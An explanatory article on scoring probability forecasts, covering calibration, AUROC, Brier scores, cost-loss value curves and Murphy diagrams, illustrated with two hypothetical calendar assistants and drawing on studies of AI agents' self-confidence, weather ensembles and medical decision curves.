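| A | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.95 | 30.4% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.2 | 96% | 88% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.84 for A and 0.67 for B. It is the chance that the assistant gave a randomly chosen wanted meeting a higher probability than a randomly chosen unwanted one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

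The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration. A's AUROC stays at 0.84 after recalibration. It would also stay there if A replaced its five values with 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, which would be useless as probabilities. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to the UK weather service's seasonal forecasts, therefore presents reliability diagrams as a supplement to ROC scores.

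A curve with a larger area under it can also be lower in places. B's curve is higher below a false alarm rate of 2.7%, because only four of its 80 messages at 0.95 are mistakes.

### Asking agents about their chances

Researchers have applied these tools mostly to whether an agent completes its task, which is easier to check than what a user wants.

Agents tend to be overconfident when asked directly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports results for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which each judged their own solutions to 100 programming tasks. All three reliability curves lie below the diagonal, and Gemini predicted 77% success but achieved 22%. For GPT, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But GPT's AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, so its estimates may have contained no information about which solutions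 worked. With so little discrimination, calibrated estimates have to stay close to the overall success rate of 35%.

Newer models are better calibrated, but not always better at telling their successes from their failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, and rated their confidence after finishing. The researchers measured calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

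The paper uses one minus the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability, which rewards success as well as self-knowledge. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always puts its chance of success at 0.9 scores 0.91, while one that succeeds half the time and always says 0.5 scores 0.75, even though neither can tell its successes from its failures.

Their printed formula for AUROC also counts ties as zero. If their code uses it, agents that repeat a few round numbers will look worse than they are. On the calendar messages, it would lower A's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.77 and B's from 0.67 to 0.38.

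Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the benchmark. An agent that confidently solves a task is counted as overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, calibration looked much better on the sound ones.

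### Estimating success from the run itself

An outside program can also estimate an agent's chances from a record of its run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. From these they calculated 48 features of each run, such as the model's confidence at the first and last steps, how much it fluctuated within a step and how it changed between steps. A logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, turned the features into a probability of success. One version of the method keeps only the most useful features. On three of the eight benchmarks it compares with the agents' own stated confidence as follows:

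| Benchmark | Source of estimate | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | Features of the run | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | Features of the run | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
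| | Features of the run | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On the two harder benchmarks, the stated confidence has a Brier score above 0.5, more than double the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The features improve every figure in the table, but on HLE nearly all the gain is in calibration. The AUROC rises only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the method is still poor at picking out the questions the agent got right. A language model judged which answers were correct, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so the rate of wrong labels is probably higher than the calibration error of 0.031.

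Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can go further. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, ran three small open coding models on 200 tasks in the Bash command language, 1,014 database queries in SQL and 971 Python problems. As a model processes text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers. One of their methods measures how much these numbers change from step to step. The other averages them over the points where the agent had just chosen an action, then trains a logistic regression to predict success from the result. On Python problems with the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35.6% of them, the results were:

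| Source of estimate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, recalibrated | 0.002 | 0.520 | 0.230 | 0.00 |
| Zhang and colleagues' features | 0.038 | 0.645 | 0.218 | 0.05 |
| Internal changes between steps | 0.037 | 0.670 | 0.211 | 0.08 |
| Internal state at actions | 0.040 | 0.784 | 0.179 | 0.22 |

The skill scores are calculated here from the published Brier scores and success rate. The best-calibrated method has no skill.

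In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and the best Brier score, though not always the same one. The method based on actions beat Zhang and colleagues' features in eight of the nine, and lost on Bash tasks with DeepSeek, where there were only about 45 successes to learn from. Mammen and colleagues did not compare their methods with asking the model how likely it was to succeed. People who can use a model only through a company's online service cannot use their approach.

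### Training an agent to predict failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, tests whether training improves an agent's estimates of its own success. The agent, based on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in a text-only simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Four versions of the training rewarded confidence that matched the final outcome, and a control version rewarded only the correct format. The untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts, and training barely changed that rate.

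According to the paper, much of the apparent improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. An agent that always stated this base rate would get a Brier score in the same range.

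The most practical test is to attempt only the half of the tasks in which the agent is most confident early on. The untrained agent succeeded in 36.2% of these, against 20.1% overall. After training, the figure was between 34.9% and 36.2%, so training did not improve it. The untrained agent's estimates were already useful to a user despite their very poor calibration. If each task gets the same number of attempts, skipping the other half would avoid about 60% of the failures and lose only a tenth of the successes.

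Training helped the agent recognize hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, when the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step every time. In the main test, training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Training did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although a second simulation showed signs of this improvement early in the run.

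### Many dependent steps

An agent can be perfectly calibrated at each step of a task and still have no reliable estimate for the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. If both steps depend on the same correct guess, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If the second step fails whenever the first succeeds, the chance is zero.

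Errors in the step probabilities also compound. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and an agent gives each a 95% chance of success when the true chance is 90%. The agent would estimate a 60% chance of finishing the task, but the true chance is 35%. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer questions in chains of four. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the probabilities in a chain.

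Lin and colleagues also asked agents to estimate at every step the probability that the whole task would succeed. The table gives the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, early and late in the runs. HotpotQA questions require several searches.

| Agent | Task | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
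| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were heavily overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 estimates. One reason is that successful runs end early. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46 steps and 13.5% on the hardest. An agent still working near the 50-step limit is probably failing, but the agents did not lower their estimates nearly enough. Predicting success from the step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.76 for the Qwen runs and 0.77 for the Llama runs, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' own estimates. Llama's score of 0.29 means its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

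A single reliability diagram for all steps can hide this pattern, because underconfidence early on cancels part of the overconfidence later. Recalibrating on all steps at once can also leave the late overconfidence in place. For the first agent in the table, one correction fitted to all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A monitor that decides whether to stop a long run therefore needs a separate calibration check for late steps.

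### Changed tasks, tools and users

A correction that works in one setting may fail in another. Zhang and colleagues trained their method on one benchmark and applied it to others. Moving from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, another test of factual knowledge, did no harm. Moving from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to HLE raised the calibration error to 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the version trained on HLE itself. The AUROC was about 0.64 in both cases, which means the method ranked the runs equally well. A new correction based on a modest number of HLE runs might therefore have removed most of the added error.

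Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 for a version trained directly on GAIA. They present this as a step toward a universal calibrator. But its Brier score was worse (0.245 against 0.233), as was its AUROC (0.647 against 0.686), so it would be worse for deciding which runs to trust.

New tools may have a similar effect. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) examines whether an agent's miscalibration differs between tools that retrieve information and tools that run code. Running code gives definite feedback that an agent can check its reasoning against, whereas a search can return pages that are wrong but convincing. An assistant calibrated with one kind of tool may therefore not be calibrated with the other.

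A new user can break calibration even if the assistant works exactly as before. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to earlier research showing that the link between stated probability and observed frequency changes with the base rate. Suppose we give the recalibrated assistant A to someone who wants a meeting in only 10% of messages instead of 25%. We assume that wanted and unwanted messages look the same to A as before, so its hit rates and false alarm rates don't change:

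| Recalibrated probability | Share wanted by the new user |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 8% |
| 0.40 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 57% |

Every point is below the diagonal again, although the AUROC is still 0.84. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct this without collecting a new record for each probability. The odds of a wanted meeting have fallen from 1:3 to 1:9, so dividing A's odds by three gives the right odds. This works only if the two users want the same kinds of meetings. If the new user welcomes sales calls and avoids committee meetings, A will rank the messages in the wrong order, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that.

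## The cost-loss model and the value curve

The right response to a calibrated probability depends on who is using it. Two people can hear the same 30% chance of frost and be right to act differently, because one owns an orchard and the other a few potted plants. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model to turn the probability into a decision and to calculate how much a forecast is worth to each user.

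### When a precaution pays

The model has one event, one precaution and two amounts of money. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, uses the example of gritting roads against ice. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on roads that nobody has gritted, accidents and delays cost L. The model assumes that gritting prevents this loss entirely:

| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
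| Grit the roads | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Suppose the probability of ice is p. Gritting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Gritting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or

p > C/L.

The user should take the precaution when the probability of the event exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If gritting costs $10,000 and ice on untreated roads costs $100,000, the ratio is 0.1, and the road authority should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%. On nights with a 15% chance of ice, gritting will be unnecessary 85% of the time, but not gritting would cost more on average. A precaution that costs more than the loss is never worth taking, so only ratios between 0 and 1 matter.

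The idea is about a century old. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström and Bilham both analyzed yes-or-no weather warnings in a similar way in 1922. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces the version with probabilities to a 1950 paper by Thompson, who presented it as a "principle of calculated risk." Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the decision rule to Thompson and Glenn Brier, who published it in 1955. Carter tested the rule on 24-hour rain forecasts for Boston from April to September 1967, and it had the lowest average expense of the strategies compared at most cost-loss ratios.

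Murphy appears to have been the first to turn the model into a measure of forecast performance, in 1977. According to Wilks, nobody seems to have used the measure until he and Richardson rediscovered it more than 20 years later.

### What a forecast saves

We measure a forecast's value by comparing the user's average expense in four situations. Let b be the base rate of the event.

- Always protecting costs C every time.
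- Never protecting costs L whenever the event occurs, which averages bL.
- Using the forecast costs C for every hit and every false alarm, and L for every miss.
- Knowing the truth in advance means paying C only when the event is coming, which averages bC.

Someone who knows the base rate but has no forecast can choose the cheaper of the first two strategies. A forecast is worth something only if it improves on that choice. Its relative value is the saving it brings, as a share of the saving that perfect knowledge would bring:

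relative value = (expense without forecast − expense with forecast) / (expense without forecast − expense with perfect knowledge).

A relative value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than knowing the base rate. A negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecast. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) points out that users can convert relative value into money if they know how much a perfect forecast would save them.

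Wilks gives an invented set of perfectly calibrated forecasts of bad weather, with a base rate of 30%. The forecaster can either publish the probabilities or issue a plain warning whenever the probability reaches a set level. For a user who can spend $10 to prevent a loss of $100, the results are as follows:

| Strategy | Average expense per decision | Relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $30.00 | −2.86 |
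| Follow warnings issued from 50% | $11.80 | −0.26 |
| Always protect | $10.00 | 0 |
| Follow warnings issued from 30% | $8.10 | 0.27 |
| Protect whenever the probability is 10% or more | $7.10 | 0.41 |
| Protect only when the event is coming | $3.00 | 1 |

For this user, warnings issued only when the forecast probability reaches 50% are worse than no forecast at all. The forecaster's judgment is the same in every row that uses it, but this user should protect from 10% and gets no warning between 10% and 50%. Wilks writes that a forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings is "usurping the role of the decision makers" without knowing their costs.

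### Why the value peaks at the base rate

A value curve plots relative value against the cost-loss ratio r = C/L, so each point on the horizontal axis represents a different kind of user. For a yes-or-no forecast, the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F and the base rate b determine the shape of the curve.

When r is above b, the best strategy without a forecast is never to protect. Compared with that, each hit saves L − C and each false alarm wastes C. Perfect knowledge would save L − C on every event. Dividing the one by the other gives

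relative value = H − F × r(1 − b) / [b(1 − r)].

As r rises, the fraction multiplying F grows, so the value falls.

When r is below b, the best strategy without a forecast is always to protect. Each correct negative now saves C, and each miss costs an extra L − C, so

relative value = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × b(1 − r) / [r(1 − b)].

This time the fraction shrinks as r rises, so the value increases until r reaches b. At that point both fractions equal 1 and both formulas give H − F. The value of a yes-or-no forecast is therefore greatest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. That peak value is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which Peirce proposed as a score in 1884.

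The value curve peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, because always protecting and never protecting cost the same on average there, and knowing the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them. When the ratio is near 0, protection is so cheap relative to the loss that the user should nearly always buy it. When the ratio is near 1, protection is hardly ever worth buying. In both cases, a forecast rarely changes the decision, and its occasional errors are expensive.

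The formulas also imply that a yes-or-no forecast has value only for users whose cost-loss ratio lies between how often the event follows a "no" and how often it follows a "yes." Users with a higher ratio do best not to protect even after a "yes," and users with a lower ratio do best to protect even after a "no." Thompson showed in 1952 that unless a forecast is perfect, some users always gain nothing from it.

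Despite their negative skill score, Finley's tornado forecasts had value for anyone with a cost-loss ratio between 0.009 and 0.28, because a tornado followed 0.9% of the negative forecasts and 28% of the positive ones. The value peaked at 0.52, where the ratio equaled the base rate of 1.8%. A resident whose precautions cost a tenth of the potential loss would have got 39% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

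Modern forecasts show the same peak. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI weather models to predict power outages so that utilities can send repair crews in advance. The forecasts are most valuable at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the outages. Their peak value is 0.377 one day ahead and still 0.302 five days ahead.

### Richardson's rain forecasts

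The best-known value curves come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Besides issuing a single forecast, the center runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasters call this set of runs an ensemble, and the share of runs in which it rains serves as a probability of rain.

In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson compared a single run with the ensemble at forecasting, five days ahead, whether more than 1 mm of precipitation would fall in 24 hours. The forecasts covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics during the winter of 2001–02. The single run gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. These limits imply that more than 1 mm fell after about 60% of the "yes" forecasts and 20% of the "no"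 forecasts.

The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to every user, and it helped users at cost-loss ratios where the single forecast had no value. Users could act at different probabilities, such as 20% for someone with a ratio of 0.2 and 80% for someone with a ratio of 0.8. No single threshold did nearly as well across all users, because a fixed threshold turns the ensemble into a yes-or-no forecast with one hit rate, one false alarm rate and a limited range of users it can help.

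Acting at the wrong threshold can eliminate a forecast's value. In an earlier test, Richardson used six-day forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe in early 1998. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of a perfect forecast by acting when the probability reached 10%, but none by waiting for 50%. A 50% threshold is right only for users with a ratio of 0.5, and most published ratios for weather users are much lower.

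The gain from probabilities can be large compared with other improvements to a forecast. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) found that for many users the ensemble's probabilities were more valuable than a single forecast made closer to the event. Palmer and Richardson compared the ensemble with ECMWF's more detailed high-resolution forecast for European rain in the summer of 2014. The ensemble had more value at every cost-loss ratio, and the high-resolution forecast had none at high and low ratios. Forecasters can use past errors to turn a single forecast into a probability, much as the frequencies above do for Finley's. This helps, but Palmer and Richardson report that the ensemble remains better several days ahead.

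### An AI weather system with and without probabilities

The same comparison is possible for AI weather models. Aardvark Weather is a neural network that produces forecasts directly from raw observations, but it gives only one forecast at a time. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned it into an ensemble of 49 runs. They added random noise in the part of the network that processes observations, randomly switched off pieces of the part that steps the weather forward, and briefly retrained both parts. They tested the ensemble on 337 forecasts from 2018. The events they tested were unusually high or low values of temperature, wind and pressure, each occurring about 10% of the time.

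One day ahead, the single forecast had value only for cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. Ten days ahead, the single forecast's peak value had fallen to 0.07, but the ensemble's was still 0.32.

Part of this gain may come from the retraining, which also made the average of the runs 11% more accurate than the original forecast. But better accuracy can't explain all of it. For temperatures two to four days ahead at about 30 weather stations in the Pacific, the ensemble had more value than the single forecast even though its average was less accurate.

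Strong winds at weather stations were a partial exception. One day ahead, the ensemble had a higher peak value than the single forecast, 0.34 against 0.23, but it helped only users with ratios from 0.04 to 0.25. The single forecast helped those with ratios from 0.08 to 0.28, so a user with a ratio of 0.27 did better with it. Almeida and colleagues didn't recalibrate the ensemble's probabilities, and its runs at the stations tended to be too similar, which makes probabilities overconfident. This may be why the ensemble didn't help users with ratios just above 0.25.

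### Wrong actions and missed actions

The cost-loss table doesn't quite fit an assistant. A road authority pays for grit even when ice forms, but a user loses nothing when an assistant adds a meeting they want to their calendar. The user cares about how much harm the assistant's mistakes do.

The weather model can be restated in the same terms by comparing each outcome with the best choice in hindsight. If no ice forms, the best choice was to do nothing, so gritting was a mistake that cost C. If ice does form, the best choice was to spend C on gritting. Doing nothing cost L, so this mistake cost an extra L − C. A wrong action therefore costs C and a missed one costs L − C. Together they add up to L, so the threshold is

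cost of a wrong action / (cost of a wrong action + cost of a missed action) = C / (C + L − C) = C/L.

The rule also follows directly from the two mistakes. If the user wants a meeting with probability p, creating an entry risks a wrong action with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing risks a missed one with probability p. The expected costs are equal when p is at this threshold. Richardson derives a more general version in which all four combinations of action and outcome have their own cost, and shows that the formula for relative value still holds. It takes a simple form here:

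relative value = 1 − (cost of the assistant's mistakes / cost of mistakes under the better fixed strategy).

The two fixed strategies are to create an entry for every message and to create none.

Suppose an unwanted entry costs the user 5 minutes and a missed meeting costs 15. The ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, so the assistant should create an entry when the probability is above 25%. If the assistant also sends invitations to clients, an unwanted entry might cost 17 minutes of apologies. If a missed meeting costs only 3 minutes because a colleague will call to ask where the user is, the ratio is 0.85. The same assistant should then be far more cautious. (This leaves aside the option of asking the user.)

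The costs and losses can include things other than time and money. Palmer and Richardson count human suffering as part of the loss from a disaster, although it must still be expressed as a number. Richardson suggests asking users which outcomes they prefer. Users compare a guaranteed outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the probability of the best outcome at which they become indifferent shows how good or bad the guaranteed outcome is to them. This method also accounts for people who dislike risk, who will protect themselves at probabilities below C/L to avoid a large loss. Richardson thinks they are probably the majority.

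The model is less suitable when decisions depend on each other. A grower may have to decide every night for weeks whether to protect a crop from frost, but can lose the crop only once. Wilks shows that even two such nights require a much more complicated analysis that works backward from the last decision. The simple model fits calendar entries reasonably well because they are mostly separate decisions, but it would be much less suitable for an agent halfway through a long task.

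### What the two calendar assistants are worth

The table gives the relative value of assistants A and B for three users. For each user, one mistake of each kind takes a total of 20 minutes. "A at face value" creates an entry whenever A's stated probability exceeds the user's ratio. "A recalibrated" does the same with A's recalibrated probabilities.

| Cost-loss ratio | Unwanted entry | Missed meeting | A at face value | A recalibrated | B |
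|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 17 minutes | 3 minutes | −0.13 | 0 | 0.21 |

Creating no entries would make the first user miss all 250 wanted meetings and lose 250 × 15 = 3,750 minutes. Creating an entry for every message would lose the same amount of time, because the ratio equals the base rate. Taken at face value, A creates 500 entries, 280 of them unwanted, and misses 30 meetings. The user loses 1,400 + 450 = 1,850 minutes to these mistakes, so A saves 1,900 of the 3,750 minutes, or 51%. B creates 80 entries, four of them unwanted, but misses 174 meetings, so the user loses 2,630 minutes.

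B becomes the better choice for users who are more worried about unwanted entries. Its 80 confident judgments are right 95% of the time, so even a user with a ratio of 0.85 can rely on them. A has no group of messages that reliable. Recalibrated A is worth more than B for ratios between 0.06 and about 0.53, and B is worth more from there up to 0.95. At a ratio of 0.15, for example, A is worth 0.40 and B only 0.04. A has the better Brier score, but that score averages over users, so it doesn't show that many of them would be better off with B.

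A's value at 0.85 is negative because A is miscalibrated. This user should act only when the probability is above 0.85. A gives 100 messages a probability of 0.9 and creates entries for all of them, but the user wants only 80 of those meetings, so the real probability is 0.8, which is below the threshold. The 80 correct entries save 240 minutes and the 20 unwanted ones waste 340, so the user loses 100 minutes compared with having no assistant. After recalibration, A would create no entries for this user, and its value would rise to zero. It can't go higher because A has no messages with a real probability above 0.8.

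The same thing happens at the other two ratios, but A's better judgments outweigh it there. The user at 0.25 mistakenly acts on the 200 messages that A gives 0.3, since the user wants only 20% of those meetings. Overstated probabilities do harm only when the user's threshold lies between the stated probability and the real one. At a ratio of 0.15, no group of messages meets this condition, and A's value is 0.40 with or without recalibration.

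Recalibration leaves A's AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC does not measure this kind of harm. *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts* (Wilks, 2001) concludes that ROC curves reflect potential rather than actual skill.

Value curves can have the same limitation, depending on how researchers choose the threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value found across many thresholds for each cost-loss ratio. The paper notes that this is the most the forecasts could offer, not what a user would have gained with a threshold fixed in advance. Doing the same for A gives 0.56, 0.17 and 0, which match the recalibrated figures. A user who took A's probabilities at face value would get the lower figures obtained without recalibration.

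A fixed threshold for everyone would be much worse for some users. Suppose A's developers set it to create an entry whenever its stated probability is at least 0.5, as in the first comparison of the two assistants, which gave 120 unwanted entries and 70 missed meetings. This threshold happens to be the best choice for the user at 0.25, with a value of 0.56. The value falls to −0.17 for the user at 0.65 and to −2.0 for the user at 0.85. A value of −2.0 means that A's mistakes do three times as much harm as having no calendar entries at all.

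## What a single score hides when users differ

Assistant A has a better Brier score than B, but B is the better choice for a user who minds unwanted entries much more than missed meetings. This can happen because the Brier score is an average over users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the ratios of an assistant's actual users may be distributed quite differently.

### The Brier score as an average over users

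As in the calendar example, we compare users for whom a wrong action and a missed one add up to the same total cost, which we now set to 1. For a user with cost-loss ratio r, a wrong action costs r and a missed one costs 1 − r. These costs are the user's regret, the extra cost of their choice compared with the best choice in hindsight, which is zero when the decision is correct.

Suppose an assistant states a probability p for one message, and each user acts if p is above their own ratio. If the meeting turns out to be unwanted, the users who made a mistake are those with ratios from 0 to p, who created an entry. Each of them loses r. With users spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average loss is

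∫₀ᵖ r dr = p²/2.

If the meeting turns out to be wanted, the mistake was to do nothing. Users with ratios from p to 1 made it, and each loses 1 − r:

∫ₚ¹ (1 − r) dr = (1 − p)²/2.

The squared error of the forecast is p² in the first case and (1 − p)² in the second, so the average regret is half the squared error either way. Averaging over all the messages gives

Brier score = 2 × average regret.

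Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. The result means we can read a Brier score as an average loss. If one mistake of each kind wastes 20 minutes in total, this group of users loses an average of 1.30 minutes per message with A, which scores 0.130, and 1.44 minutes with B.

We can also split the integral at 0.5 to see which users the score comes from:

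| Cost-loss ratio | More costly mistake | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Missed meeting | 0.0755 | 0.0977 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unwanted entry | 0.0545 | 0.0463 |
| All | | 0.1300 | 0.1440 |

A wins overall because its lead in the first row is larger than B's lead in the second. Anyone who reports only the totals assumes that half the users are in each row. If more than 73% of users were in the second row, B would have the lower average regret.

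The score also treats every user as having the same amount at stake. If a lawyer loses ten times as much from a mistake as a student does, the score still gives the two equal weight.

Other scores weight users differently. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Flores and colleagues show that it is also an average of regret, but with weights of 1/[r(1 − r)]. A user with a ratio of 0.01 gets about 25 times as much weight as one with a ratio of 0.5, so the score suits evaluators who worry about rare but very damaging mistakes. With natural logarithms, A wins on this score too, by 0.417 to 0.459.

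### Murphy diagrams and dominance

An evaluator can plot the regret at each cost-loss ratio instead of averaging over users. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) named this plot the Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist who used similar ones in 1977. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. A value curve contains much of the same information, but it divides each user's saving by what perfect forecasts would save that user, so the area under it doesn't give the Brier score.

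If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second, meaning that no user does worse with the first, whatever their costs. Ehm and colleagues show that the first also scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule, since each rule's score is a weighted average of the forecaster's curve. If the curves cross, some users do better with one forecaster and some with the other, and an evaluator can give either one the better score by choosing the weights.

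The curves for A and B cross three times:

| Cost-loss ratio | Lower regret |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Equal |
| 0.1 to 0.47 | A |
| 0.47 to 0.50 | B |
| 0.50 to 0.53 | A |
| 0.53 to 0.95 | B |
| Above 0.95 | Equal |

B leads over a short range just below 0.5 because A assigns 0.5 instead of 0.4 to the 100 messages. After recalibration, the curves cross only once, at 0.53.

Recalibrated A dominates the original A, because each user now acts on the real frequencies in the same groups of messages. B dominates the constant forecast of 25%, but the original A does not, despite its better Brier score, because users with ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 would do better with the constant forecast.

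A forecaster with more information is guaranteed to dominate another only if it has all the information the other has and turns all of its own information into correct probabilities. Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts hardly ever meet the second condition and often fail the first. An assistant that reads the calendar and one that reads past emails each have information the other lacks, so we should expect their curves to cross.

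In one example, ten forecasters give probabilities for 21 world events. The data are artificial but imitate a real survey of the public. One forecaster dominates the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. One of the ten has the lowest regret over a wide range of ratios, but four others are each the best choice at some ratios.

A second example uses real forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters. In this sample, a survey of professional forecasters had lower regret at every ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates. The confidence bands for the difference exclude zero only at low ratios, so the evidence that the survey is better in general is strong only for users who would take precautions at a low probability of recession.

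### The dispute in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued over the same problem. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider patients whose cancer may have spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while missing the spread lets the cancer return. If missing it is 19 times worse than operating unnecessarily, surgeons should operate whenever the probability of spread is above 5%.

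Assel and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, which plots a quantity called net benefit against this threshold:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × r/(1 − r),

with both counts given as shares of all patients. A net benefit of 0.10 is as good as correctly treating 100 sick patients in every 1,000 and nobody unnecessarily. They compare two tests for a condition that 20% of patients have:

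| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score favors the specific test, which misses half of the sick patients. It also ranks treating nobody far above treating everyone. Net benefit at 5% reverses both rankings. The Brier scores in the table are calculated with each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. If the observed frequencies are used instead, the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

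The reversal happens because the two tests' curves cross at a threshold of 20% on the Murphy diagram. The sensitive test is better below that threshold and the specific test is better above it. Four fifths of the users the Brier score averages over have thresholds above 20%, but none of the surgeons in this example do.

Miscalibrated models show the same problem. Assel and colleagues compare a model that overestimates risk with one that underestimates it. The first has the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.154) but the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148), because overestimating risk does less harm than underestimating it when missing a case is the main danger.

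Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, defends the Brier score as a measure of how close predictions are to the true risks, and recommends adding measures of calibration and clinical usefulness. In one example, a patient's true risk is 10%. A model that predicts 0% has a better expected score than one that predicts 25% (0.1000 against 0.1125), although many people would prefer the second model. The first estimate misleads patients with thresholds below 10%, while the second misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%, a wider range. The Brier score penalizes both errors, but only the first matters to a doctor treating someone with a threshold of 5%.

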